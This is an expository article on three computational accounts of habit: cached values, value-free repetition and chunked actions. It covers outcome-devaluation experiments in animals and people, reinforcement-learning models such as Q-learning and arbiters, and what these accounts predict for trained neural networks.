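# Three accounts of habit (cached values, value-free repetition and chunked action sequences) and what they predict for trained neural networks

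## Habits, the devaluation test and trained policies

In psychology, a habit is an action that an agent carries out in response to a situation, regardless of how much it currently values the outcome. An agent takes a goal-directed action, by contrast, because it expects a certain outcome and currently wants it. Someone who sets out for the dry cleaner's but drives straight to work has slipped from goal-directed action into habit.

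Everyday speech uses "habit" more loosely, and so do some researchers. *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* (Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2022) points out that health psychologists rely on people's reports of how automatic a behaviour feels, while researchers who study skill rely on speed, and that neither measure has a clear point at which an action becomes a habit. The stricter definition comes from the theory of animal learning that Anthony Dickinson and others developed in the 1980s. On that theory, a rat that learns to press a lever for food forms one link between the press and the food, and another directly between the surroundings (the cage, the lever, perhaps a tone) and the press. Early on, the rat presses because it expects food and wants it. With enough repetition, the surroundings alone may set off the press. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit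 and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) observes that the rat will then work for a pellet it would reject if someone offered it.

Similarly, a trained neural network that keeps steering towards something worthless may have that thing as a goal, or it may only be doing what training made likely in that situation. Psychologists and neuroscientists have three accounts of how animals come to keep pursuing outcomes they no longer value, and each has a plausible counterpart in a trained network.

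### The devaluation test

The usual way to tell habit from goal-directed action is outcome devaluation. The experimenter makes a trained outcome worthless, then checks whether the agent still performs the action that produced it. An experiment in *Stimulus control of habits* (Turner and Balleine, 2023) shows why the order of these steps matters.

The experiment began by training twenty hungry rats to press two levers for sucrose pellets. A combination of sound and light signalled which lever currently delivered them. A correct press earned a pellet only after a random wait, averaging 15 seconds in the early sessions and 30 in the later ones. Training has to come first so that the rat can learn what pressing brings. The rewards are irregular because animals used to a pellet for every press give up soon after the pellets stop, leaving the experimenter too few presses to count.

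The experimenters then devalued the pellets away from the levers. For three days the rats ate pellets in bare cages. Immediately afterwards, half were injected with lithium chloride, which makes a rat ill, and half with harmless salt solution. The first group soon ate far fewer pellets. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, stress that the value changes in this step while the action is absent. If the rats had fallen ill just after pressing, the illness would have punished the press itself, and even a rat that didn't know what pressing leads to would have pressed less. Because pressing and illness were kept apart, a rat has a reason to stop only if it can combine the knowledge that pressing brings pellets with the knowledge that pellets are now bad.

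The rats then went back to the levers, with the signals running as before but no pellets. Psychologists call this testing in extinction. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain that experimenters withhold the food to prevent new learning about its value during the test. A single pellet could teach the rat that pressing now has a bad outcome, and even heavily trained pressing drops fast after the rat learns this. A control group is necessary because every rat slows down when the food stops. If the devalued group presses clearly less than the controls, the pressing was goal-directed. If the two groups press at about the same rate, the experimenter records devaluation insensitivity and, by convention, calls the action a habit.

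A devaluation test also needs a check that the outcome has lost its value. Turner and Balleine ran a further session in which the rats did receive pellets, and the treated rats pressed less than the controls, so the aversion was real. This check also matters in experiments on people, many of which devalue a snack by letting participants eat their fill of it. A full participant knows that nobody will make them eat what they earn, and may keep collecting the snack for later, which is goal-directed behaviour that looks exactly like habit. To address this problem, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, replaced food with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss.

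When each animal learns two actions, one action can serve as a partial control for the other. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats had learned one action for grain pellets and another for sucrose pellets. They ate one of the foods freely for an hour, then had ten minutes in which they could perform both actions but neither was rewarded. A goal-directed rat should shift away from the action that had earned the food it just ate and toward the other action, whereas a rat that has merely lost its appetite or is tired should do less of both.

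The other standard test is contingency degradation, in which the experimenter leaves the outcome's value unchanged but breaks or reverses the link between the action and the outcome. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, for example, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) rewarded people more often for withholding a response than for responding.

### Three accounts of one failure

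Three accounts of habit explain why an agent might keep taking an action after its outcome has lost its worth. Daw and his co-authors model habit as a cached value. The agent stores a number for how much reward an action has led to, but the number doesn't record which outcome produced it, so it doesn't change when that outcome is devalued. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2018), in *Habits without Values*, model habit as value-free repetition, in which taking an action in a situation makes the agent likelier to take it there again, whatever followed. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, favour action chunks, in which the agent selects a whole sequence of actions as one unit and runs it to the end without evaluating the outcomes of the individual steps.

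An agent of any of these kinds can keep pressing after devaluation, so the basic test does not separate them. The problem is that the test defines habit by the absence of an effect. Goal-directed control produces a drop in responding that is specific to the devalued outcome, and it is hard to see how an agent could produce that drop without some knowledge of what the action leads to. Experimenters infer habit when they find no difference in responding between the devalued and non-devalued groups.

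A devaluation test can show no difference between devalued and control animals for many reasons. A rat may be confused, may never have learned which action brings which food, or may be trying things out because it has noticed that the pellets have stopped. Balleine and Dezfouli add that an agent may know what outcome an action brings and know that it no longer wants that outcome, yet fail to combine the two. That agent has a faulty goal-directed system and perhaps no habit. Animal experiments also often use small groups, which makes real differences easy to miss, and the gap between devalued and control animals tends to be widest early in the test, so averaging over a long session can hide it. Watson and colleagues discuss both problems under the heading of habits as null effects.

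Even a carefully run devaluation test with a solid null result doesn't show which account of habit is correct. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) faced this problem in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, where they designed a devaluation experiment to compare weak goal-directed control with excess habit in an AI agent. They left out the repetition account because it predicted the same results as excess habit under every intervention they had planned.

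The accounts don't have to exclude one another. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) describes an experiment by Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman in which people's choices showed signs of both cached values and chunked sequences in the same task. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a habit. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent consulting a stored value is still choosing by value, so they classify cached values as goal-directed. If habit is defined as above, by disregard for the outcome's current worth, all three mechanisms qualify, and the interesting disagreement is about what the agent has stored.

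### Juice and water

A small example helps compare the accounts. An agent at a junction can turn left and press a lever for juice, worth 1.0, or turn right and press a lever for water, worth 0.4. After long training, it turns left almost every time. Then, away from the junction, the juice's value drops to 0 while the water's stays at 0.4. The agent returns to the junction for a test in which no drinks arrive.

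A goal-directed agent works out what each action leads to. Left leads to juice, now worth 0, and right leads to water, worth 0.4, so it turns right on the very first trial. The first trial matters because almost any agent that learns from reward would eventually stop turning left if it kept collecting worthless juice. The experimenter withholds the drinks to prevent this learning. An agent acting from habit still turns left and presses, even though it now values water more than juice.

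The example has two steps, a turn and a press, because the three accounts differ about the moment between them, when an agent could reassess and stop.

### Policies, values and training

Most of the vocabulary for the comparison comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents that learn from reward. A policy maps what an agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. Partway through training, a policy might give a probability of 0.9 to turning left at the junction and 0.1 to turning right.

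A value function gives the reward an agent can expect from some point onwards. It comes in two forms, one for situations and one for actions taken in situations. The paper *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) states the standard relation between them:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Q(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is an action, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action, Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking it, and V(s) is the expected reward from the situation as a whole. The value of a situation is an average over actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. With the probabilities above, and a press that always follows the turn, the junction is worth 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 before devaluation and, under the same policy, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 afterwards. These are the true values, and the agent's estimate from training may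 still be 0.94 after devaluation.

Learning methods differ in which of these quantities they use. Murphy's (2024) textbook *Reinforcement Learning* has separate chapters on value-based, policy-based and model-based methods. A value-based agent learns values and picks actions by comparing them. Policy-based training adjusts the action probabilities directly. A model-based agent predicts what its actions will lead to and plans with those predictions, which is the engineering counterpart of goal-directed control.

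Many systems use an actor-critic arrangement, which combines a policy (the actor) with a value function (the critic). The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates future reward. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) explains that the error in the critic's estimate is used to improve the actor. If a left turn works out better than the critic estimated, training makes the left turn more probable. The critic is there to train the actor, so in the standard arrangement a developer can discard it after training and run the actor alone.

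Some policies are trained without rewards. In behaviour cloning, a developer trains a policy to predict the actions of a demonstrator, such as a person steering a robot arm. A policy cloned from a demonstrator who always went for the juice would learn to turn left at the junction, even if its training data didn't mention juice or its value. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a network learns from a large, general body of data, before any training for a particular use. For a language model, the data is mostly text and the task is to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). Developers often follow pretraining with further training on demonstrations, rewards, or both.

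### Testing a network whose weights no longer change

All this training acts on a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Developers commonly freeze the weights before they put a network to use. Schulz and Scheuber explain that a language model's reply then depends on its weights, its context (the text available to it) and a random draw among the options that the weights and context allow. Since the weights are fixed and the draw doesn't depend on the juice's value, a frozen network can respond to devaluation only through its inputs.

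A rat carries information about the devaluation into the test, as a full stomach or a memory of being ill. For a frozen network, the experimenter has to supply that information through an observation giving the current worth of juice, a record of an earlier encounter with spoiled juice, or a sentence saying that juice is now worthless. If the inputs at the junction are the same as they were in training, the action probabilities are also the same, and the network turns left. Even a network that works out the consequences of each turn before choosing would do this, because its information would be out of date, so insensitivity to devaluation under these conditions does not show whether a network is acting from habit.

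Schulz and Scheuber propose a design that takes account of this. Two identical copies of an agent learn through rewards which response each cue calls for, but one gets far more training. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment or by telling the agent that the outcome is worthless, and tests the agent without feedback. Setting the reward to zero works only if the separate phase changes the weights, which must be unfrozen for a while, or leaves a record that stays in the context. This method also needs the same precaution as the work with rats, because if the agent turns left during that phase and earns nothing, further training may simply weaken the left turn. Telling the agent avoids that risk, but the effect lasts only as long as the message remains in the context.

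One advantage of networks as subjects is that an experimenter can copy a trained network exactly, so that the control and devalued groups differ only in the devaluation. Choices still vary between runs because they are sampled at random, so the comparison has to cover many runs of each copy.

An agent may keep pursuing an outcome even when its inputs show that the outcome has lost its value. Suppose the agent at the junction has an input that gives the value of juice, and that this input was 1.0 on every training trial. The network never had to learn to use the input, so it may still turn left when the value is 0. A language model could do better, since its pretraining text contains many cases of people who stop pursuing things that have lost their value.

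## Theory: habits as cached values

The idea that habits are cached values goes back to Edward Thorndike's experiments on cats in the 1890s. He shut a cat in a box, with food in view outside, and timed how long it took to get out, for example by clawing at a loop of string. With practice, a cat's time might fall from 300 seconds to six or seven. He concluded that an action followed by something satisfying becomes more likely in the same situation, a principle he called the law of effect.

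Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain that in Thorndike's view the reward strengthens the link between a situation and an action but is not part of what the animal learns. So a practised cat claws at the loop because it is in the box, whether or not it expects food. Edward Tolman argued instead that animals learn maps of what leads to what and act on the outcomes they expect.

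The law of effect doesn't specify how much a single reward should strengthen an action, or how an action gets credit for a reward that arrives several steps later. Model-free reinforcement learning specifies both. A model-free agent learns how good its actions are without learning what they lead to. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman) describes this strategy as roughly a form of the law of effect.

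### How an agent learns a cached value

Suppose an agent in situation s takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. One common model-free method, Q-learning, then makes two calculations:

δ = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

Q(s, a) is the agent's stored number for taking a in s. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the highest stored number among the actions available in the new situation, or 0 if the trial has ended. It serves as an estimate of all the reward still to come. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error, which is positive when the outcome is better than the stored number implied and negative when it is worse. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much δ changes the stored number.

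Q-learning is a temporal-difference method, which means it learns from the gap between one prediction and the next. A simpler temporal-difference method stores values only for situations and uses the error r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The agent at the junction has α = 0.1, γ = 1 and initial stored values of 0. On its first trip it turns left, receives nothing and reaches the lever, where pressing has a stored value of 0, so the value of the turn stays at 0. It then presses the lever, gets juice worth 1.0 and raises the value of the press to 0.1. On the second trip, the turn leads to a situation worth 0.1, so the value of the turn rises to 0.01, while the value of the press rises to 0.19. With enough trips, both values approach 1.0. The value of the turn lags behind because the turn earns no direct reward and its value comes entirely from the stored value of the press.

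### Why the number does not change with the juice

The update records the size of a reward but not its source. If the left lever had delivered juice worth 0.6 and a biscuit worth 0.4, the agent would store 1.0. On learning that juice was now worthless, it should lower this value to 0.4, but it could not work that out, because 1.0 could also have come from juice worth 0.9 and a biscuit worth 0.1. Drummond and Niv make the same point about any sum of future rewards: a model-free agent does not store the breakdown it would need to correct one part of the total.

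When juice is the only reward, the agent faces a further obstacle because the update changes only the value of the action just taken. During devaluation, the agent encounters the spoiled juice away from the junction and may well learn that drinking juice is worth 0. In Daw and colleagues' model, both a planning agent and a caching agent can learn this, but only the planning agent uses it to re-evaluate earlier actions such as the turn. The caching agent's value for turning left stays at 1.0 until it turns left again.

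Learning only from experience, the agent would make nine trips to the left for worthless juice before it switched to the right for water. This assumes, for simplicity, that the turn and the press are one action with one stored value, and that the agent always picks the side with the higher value. Left starts at 1.0 and right at 0.4. Each trip to the left brings a reward of 0, so the prediction error is minus the stored value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent therefore keeps nine-tenths of that value after each trip. The value is 0.9 after one trip, 0.81 after two, and 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, after eight, which is still higher than the value of water. The ninth trip lowers it to about 0.39, so the agent turns right on the tenth.

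The number of trips before the agent switches depends on the learning rate. With α at 0.5 it would need two trips, and with α at 0.01 it would need 92. If the juice had become unpleasant, with a value of −1, four trips would be enough at the original rate. Storing separate values for the turn and the press slows the correction, because the turn's value moves towards the press's value, which is still falling. After n trips the press is worth 0.9ⁿ and the turn is worth 0.9ⁿ(1 + n/9), so the agent goes left twenty times before it switches.

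In an extinction test, every trip brings a reward of 0 whether or not the experimenter has devalued the juice. A control agent that still likes juice therefore gives up on the left after nine trips, just as the devalued agent does. Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues note in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world* (2018) that model-free agents slow down in such a test just because rewards have stopped. The cached-value account therefore predicts that responding will decline at the same rate in devalued and control animals, and it does not require either group to keep pressing for long.

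### Dividing control by uncertainty

After moderate training, rats usually press a lever less once its food has been devalued, but after long training on a single lever they may press as much as before. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum leaves even heavily trained rats sensitive to devaluation, while damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Daw and colleagues concluded that the brain contains both a planner and a cache, and that either can take over when the other fails. They then asked how the brain should choose between the two when their outputs differ.

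They proposed that the agent should rely on whichever system's estimate is less uncertain. In their model, each system holds a probability distribution over the value of each action, and the variance of that distribution measures its uncertainty. For each action in each situation, the agent takes the mean of the distribution with the smaller variance as its value estimate, Q(s, a). It then chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)). A larger β makes it favour the highest-valued action more strongly.

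Uncertainty here means not knowing the true odds. An agent betting on a coin it knows is fair can't predict the result of a toss, but it can be sure of its average payoff. It would be uncertain in this sense if it didn't know whether the coin was fair.

Early in training, planning gives more certain estimates than caching does. Once a planner has found juice behind the left lever, it can immediately work out that it should turn left. With caching, information about the juice reaches the values of earlier actions only one step at a time, as the slow rise of the turn's value from 0 to 0.01 illustrated.

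Practice gradually removes this advantage. A cached estimate improves with each visit, and looking it up takes no calculation. Planning requires searching a branching set of possible futures, and a full search is rarely feasible, so the planner takes shortcuts. Daw and his co-authors represented the resulting errors as noise added at every step of the search. More training doesn't remove this noise, so for an action far enough from the reward, the cached estimate eventually becomes more certain than the planned one. Neither estimate becomes perfectly certain, because the model allows for changes in the world and gives older experience less weight.

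This explanation also predicts where habits should fail to form. In the simulations, a rat had to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray. After long training, the cache controlled the lever press, but the planner still controlled the tray entry, which is one step closer to the food. Real rats show a similar pattern, although the main experiment that Daw and colleagues cite found a significant effect for tray entries only after pooling the intact rats with two groups that had brain damage. Drummond and Niv describe a clearer case, in which rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When tested after eating their fill, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less.

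A choice between two actions with different rewards should also delay habit. It spreads the agent's experience over more actions and situations, which hurts the cache more than the planner because the cache needs more data. In simulations of this task, even the lever press stayed under the planner's control after long training, in line with experiments on rats.

In some experiments, rats have to taste a food in its devalued state before they work less for it. The standard psychological explanation is that the goal-directed system has to learn the food's new value. On the uncertainty theory, tasting the food reduces the planner's uncertainty, which helps it override the cache. The uncertainty theory therefore predicts, unlike the standard view, that a rat whose caching system has been disabled should not need the taste.

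### Dividing control by the cost of time

The model depends heavily on the added noise, which Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) call ad hoc in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. They also object that the model's planner runs all the time, even when the cache is in control, so forming a habit would never save time. Rats do seem to save time. Early in training, a rat often pauses at a junction and looks from one path to the other, and it does this much less with practice.

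In their alternative, the agent consults its cached values first and plans only if planning is worth the delay. To decide, it compares how much it expects learning an action's exact value to improve its choice with the reward it could have earned in the time planning takes. That forgone reward is the planning time multiplied by the agent's average rate of reward.

At the junction, with cached values of 1.0 for left and 0.4 for water, learning the exact value of left helps only if it turns out to be below 0.4. If it were 0.1, the agent would gain 0.3 by switching to water. The agent estimates the benefit of planning by weighting each possible gain by its probability under the cached distribution and adding them up. After long training, that distribution is narrow and almost none of it lies below 0.4, so the benefit is close to 0. If planning takes two seconds and the agent earns 0.05 per second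 on average, the agent gives up 0.1 in reward by planning, so it doesn't plan. This calculation uses only cached estimates, which devaluation leaves unchanged, so the agent still doesn't plan after the juice is devalued, even if planning would have revealed that the juice was worthless.

Keramati and colleagues tested the model by changing the value of a simulated food from 1 to −1. When the change came after 40 training trials, the probability of pressing the lever fell at once to 50%, the same as for the alternative. When it came after 240 trials, the probability did not change at first. As the test continued without rewards, the average reward rate fell, so the agent gave up less reward by taking time to plan. It eventually started planning again and stopped favouring the lever. An overtrained animal should therefore break its habit partway through a long test and respond more slowly once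 it does.

The two theories also differ on when overtraining produces habits. The table shows what each predicts after long training, according to Keramati and his co-authors.

| Training | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One action, one outcome | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions available together, same outcome | Either, depending on the model's settings | Goal-directed |
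| Two actions available together, different outcomes of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two actions available together, different outcomes of clearly different value | Goal-directed | Habit |

When two outcomes are equally good, the distributions of their cached values overlap however long training lasts, so exact information stays useful and the agent keeps planning. When one outcome is clearly better, the distributions separate and the agent acts from habit. Juice at 1.0 and water at 0.4 fall in the last row, where the theories conflict. Keramati and his co-authors knew of no experiment that had tested this case. Their reading of the older theory may also be too simple. An agent that nearly always turns left gets most of its experience from turning left, which could make the cached value of that action certain enough to control its choice.

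An agent may shift towards habit without a rule for choosing between two systems. Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, simulated an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead and uses a cached value for everything beyond them. When they devalued its food after 1 to 40 training sessions, devaluation affected the agent's behaviour less after longer training. The agent quickly learned what each step leads to, but its long-run cached values took many sessions to develop and so gained influence later.

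*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* notes that researchers treated the overtraining effect as a key validation of both theories in the table and of the rival model based on repetition. Because such different models reproduce the effect, it provides little evidence for any one of them.

### Is a cached value a habit?

Some psychologists accept that model-free learning exists but deny that it explains habits, because an agent that consults a stored value is still choosing by value. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point to a long-standing view that habits form through repetition, whether or not a reward follows. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* gives the example of a dog that gets a treat whenever it obeys. Model-free learning explains well why the dog becomes more obedient, but the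 whole process depends on the value of the treats.

Miller and colleagues also cite anatomical evidence. Experiments that switch off parts of the brain separate habitual from goal-directed behaviour fairly clearly, but studies that look for model-based and model-free learning mostly find overlapping circuits, largely those that support goal-directed behaviour. Miller and colleagues cite two studies with contrary results, so this evidence is suggestive rather than decisive.

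Thorndike's work supports both the cached-value and value-free accounts, which weakens the appeal to tradition. His law of effect gives reward a central role, but he also proposed a law of exercise, which *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* describes as the principle that merely performing an action makes it more likely in future.

Defenders of the cached-value account reply that it captures what mattered in the stimulus-response theory. Drummond and Niv argue that model-free learning formalises Thorndike's view because the stored value drives the response without specifying any outcome. Pauli and colleagues treat an action's value as the strength of the habit, which good outcomes increase and bad ones reduce. On this reading, the 1.0 stored for turning left measures how strongly the junction is linked to the turn, and the agent need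 not be forecasting anything. The update equations are the same on either reading, so this part of the dispute is mostly about what to call the number. (An actor trained by a critic need not store a value at all.)

A more substantive problem, which Pauli and his co-authors acknowledge, is that well-trained animals often keep pressing when it no longer produces rewards, and even when they would get more by holding back. A model-free agent would get a negative prediction error from each unrewarded press and should stop quickly. It should also respond to free rewards, because these would raise the value of whatever else it was doing, such as grooming. Habitual animals tend not to respond in this way. The standard model therefore explains insensitivity to devaluation but not insensitivity to contingency degradation.

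Pauli and colleagues suggest two repairs. One is to let the learning rate fall as an animal gains experience of stable conditions. At the junction, a fall from 0.1 to 0.01 would increase the number of trips from nine to 92. The other is to add a process that strengthens an action each time the agent performs it, even when the reward is fully expected and the prediction error is therefore 0. This would explain how a habit can keep growing after its cached value has levelled off, but Miller and colleagues proposed the same mechanism as a replacement for cached values.

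## Theory: habits as value-free repetition

Thorndike's law of exercise holds that merely performing an action makes it more likely in future, regardless of reward. Conversely, an animal that stops performing an action in some situation becomes less likely to perform it there again. Miller and colleagues trace this view of habit to William James in 1890.

Reinforcement learning researchers formalized the law of effect but largely neglected the law of exercise. Miller and colleagues built a computational model of the law of exercise to test whether repetition could account for the main experimental findings on habit.

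### Learning from the action alone

The model stores a number H(s, a), the habit strength of action a in situation s. After each choice, it updates this number for every action that was available:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + αₕ · (x(a) − H(s, a))

Here x(a) is 1 for the action the agent just took and 0 for the others, and αₕ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the action prediction error, which is large when the agent does something unusual for that situation and close to 0 when it does the usual thing. The equation has the same form as the update for a cached value, but without a reward term.

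If the turn and the press at the junction count as one action and αₕ is 0.1, the first left turn raises the habit strength of left from 0 to 0.1, and the second raises it to 0.19. It reaches 0.41 after five left turns and 0.99 after fifty. A cached value would grow by the same steps, but only because the juice is worth 1.0. If the juice were worth 0.3, the cached value would level off at 0.3 while the habit strength still climbed towards 1.

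### Sharing control with a goal-directed controller

Besides the habit controller, the model has a goal-directed controller that learns what each action brings. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, gives simplified equations with one kind of reward. The original version tracks each kind separately, so the controller can predict juice from the left and water from the right. It multiplies each by its current worth to get a value Q(s, a), which changes as soon as the worth of the juice changes.

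A third component, the arbiter, decides how much weight each controller gets. It uses two quantities:

g = √( Σₐ π(a|s) · (Q(s, a) − V(s))² )

h = √( Σₐ (H(s, a) − H̄(s))² )

V(s) is the average value of the actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them, and H̄(s) is the plain average of the habit strengths. So g measures how much the agent's choice affects what it gets, and h measures how strongly the situation favours one response over the others. The arbiter turns them into a weight w between 0 and 1:

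w = 1 / (1 + e^(c₁g − c₂h − c₀))

The constants c₁, c₂ and c₀ set how sensitive the arbiter is to each quantity and which controller it favours by default. A strong habit pushes w up, and a choice that matters pushes it down. The model then computes a total drive towards each action and converts the drives into probabilities:

D(s, a) = w · b₁ · H(s, a) + (1 − w) · b₂ · Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = e^D(s, a) / Σₐ′ e^D(s, a′)

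The constants b₁ and b₂ scale the two contributions.

The arbiter may be unnecessary. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* argues that conflicts between habits and goals can arise without one if the agent accumulates habit strength and goal value together until it selects one action.

### What happens when the juice loses its value

Devaluation immediately reduces the goal-directed value of turning left from 1.0 to 0. It does not change habit strength, because the habit update does not depend on reward. Whether the agent keeps turning left therefore depends on how strong the habit is and how much weight it has.

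The table shows the result for an agent that has turned left 5 or 50 times. For illustration, b₁, b₂, c₁ and c₂ are 5, c₀ is −2, and the goal-directed controller always has the right values.

| | After 5 left turns | After 50 left turns |
|---|---|---|
| Habit strength of left | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Chance of turning left while juice is worth 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Weight on habit just after devaluation | 0.27 | 0.79 |
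| Chance of turning left just after devaluation | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Chance of turning left if juice comes on both sides instead | 0.68 | 0.98 |

In the right-hand column, the drive towards left after devaluation is 0.79 × 5 × 0.99, or about 3.9, and comes entirely from habit. The drive towards right is 0.21 × 5 × 0.4, or about 0.4, and comes entirely from the value of water. The agent therefore still turns left, even though it now assigns the juice no value.

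Part of the shift comes from how the model calculates g. An agent that turns left 99% of the time gets nearly the same value on every trip, so g is small even though the other choice would bring a very different drink. Before devaluation, g falls from 0.14 after five left turns to 0.06 after fifty, although the drinks have not changed. Repetition therefore strengthens the habit and also makes the choice seem to matter less.

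Now suppose the experimenter delivers the drinks again, so that every left turn brings worthless juice. A cached value would shrink with each sip. Habit strength would grow, because each left turn moves it closer to 1. Only turning right weakens the habit. One right turn lowers the strength of left from 0.99 to 0.90 and raises the strength of right from 0 to 0.10. Right would become the stronger habit after seven right turns in a row.

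Immediately after that single right turn, though, the chance of another rises from 0.03 to 0.16, partly because the habit is weaker and partly because the arbiter gives it less weight. If the agent goes back to turning left, the habit soon recovers.

The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) explains that if people's habits depended on value, learning that an outcome's value had changed should be enough to change them. On the repetition account, a person also has to start doing something else.

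### Broken contingencies, reward schedules and perseveration

The last row of the table shows contingency degradation, which is hard to explain with cached values. Juice now arrives whichever way the agent turns, so both turns have equal value and the goal-directed controller has no preference, but the habit still favours left. Because the choice no longer matters, g drops to 0, which gives the habit slightly more weight than before. The well-practised agent still turns left 98% of the time, while the less practised one drops from 94% to 68%.

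The same quantity g explains why habits form more easily on interval schedules than on ratio schedules, the two main kinds of reward schedule. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* compares a ratio schedule to a slot machine, because every press has some chance of producing a reward. It compares an interval schedule to a mailbox, because a reward becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it. Turner and Balleine trained their rats on an interval schedule.

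If one press in ten delivers a pellet on a ratio schedule, a rat that presses 30 times a minute gets about 3 pellets a minute, and one that presses 60 times gets about 6. On an interval schedule with an average wait of 30 seconds, a rat pressing at random moments 30 times a minute gets about 1.88 pellets a minute, and doubling its pressing rate raises that only to about 1.94. Miller and colleagues model such tasks by treating each rate of pressing as an action. On the ratio schedule, the choice of rate strongly affects reward, so g stays high and the goal-directed controller keeps its influence. On the interval schedule, g is small and control passes to habit sooner.

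Miller and colleagues' model also explains perseveration, the tendency to repeat an earlier choice whether or not it was rewarded. Perseveration is common in tasks where people or animals choose repeatedly between the same options, and modellers have often added a term for it to improve the fit. This model needs no such term. With two equally good drinks and the settings above, one left turn raises the chance of another from 0.50 to 0.52, and five raise it to 0.68. On this account, perseveration is an early stage of habit that appears long before anyone would run a devaluation test. Explaining both with one mechanism is attractive, but evidence for perseveration then counts as evidence about habit only for someone who already accepts that the two are linked.

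### Why repetition needs something to copy

An agent that only repeated itself could not learn to choose the juice. Suppose it turns left with a probability equal to the habit strength of left, which starts at 0.5. A left turn raises the strength to 0.55 and a right turn lowers it to 0.45. The two turns are equally likely, so the strength does not change on average. The average change is also zero at every other strength. At 0.7, for example, the strength goes up by 0.03 with probability 0.7 and down by 0.07 with probability 0.3. Chance eventually carries the strength to one extreme or the other. Of the agents that start at 0.5, half would end up always turning left for juice and half always turning right for water. The split would be the same if the left lever delivered poison.

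Something other than the habit controller has to favour the better action, and in the model the goal-directed controller does this. The habit controller learns from every action the agent takes, whichever controller chose it, so good choices become habits. Miller and colleagues describe this as passing behaviour on from one system to the other. The habit controller's update would work just as well on actions from another source, so it resembles the supervised training of networks on a demonstrator's actions.

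Control of behaviour shifts gradually from the goal-directed controller to the habit controller, and returns gradually too. In one simulation, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, until the two swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed controller soon learned that B was better, but the habit controller kept favouring A long after the swap, until the agent had chosen B consistently. The weight on the goal-directed controller fell during the first phase and rose again after the swap.

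How much an agent explores therefore affects how habitual it becomes. *A computational principle of habit formation* analyses a repetition-based habit system and a goal-directed system, where the stronger one takes full control. The boundary between habitual and flexible behaviour is probability matching, which means choosing each action in proportion to its share of the reward. At the junction, this would mean turning left on 1.0/1.4 of trips, or about 71%. An agent that turns left more often earns more but builds a habit, while one that explores more earns less but stays flexible. The agent can avoid this trade-off if it recognises which context it is in and keeps a separate habit for each, such as one for days when the juice is good and one for days when it is spoiled.

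### Action prediction errors in a Bayesian model

Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, uses nearly the same learning rule in a different architecture. The habit system again learns from the difference between the chosen action and the habitual one, and so comes to mimic the goal-directed system. But Bogacz's basic model chooses how intensely to perform one action, such as how fast to press a lever, and it combines the two systems by Bayes' theorem:

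P(a|R, s) ∝ P(R|a, s) · P(a|s)

The goal-directed system supplies P(R|a, s), the probability that an action of intensity a in situation s gets the animal the reward R it wants. The habit system supplies P(a|s), a prior expectation about how intensely the animal acts in that situation. The animal performs the most probable intensity given R and s.

If a rat usually presses once a second but no longer wants the food, its goal-directed system favours not pressing, and its habit favours one press a second. If each system's distribution over press rates is bell-shaped, the best compromise is an average of the two rates, with more weight on the system with the smaller variance. When the habit's variance is four times that of the goal-directed system, as it might be early in training, the rat presses 0.2 times a second. When the habit's variance is a quarter of the goal-directed system's, the rat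 presses 0.8 times a second. The variances set the balance, so this model needs no separate arbiter.

The simulations in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reproduce an experiment in which rats earned either 120 or 360 rewards before devaluation. Devaluation reduced pressing at the start of the test after the shorter training, and the effect depended on the amount of training. All the rats eventually slowed down.

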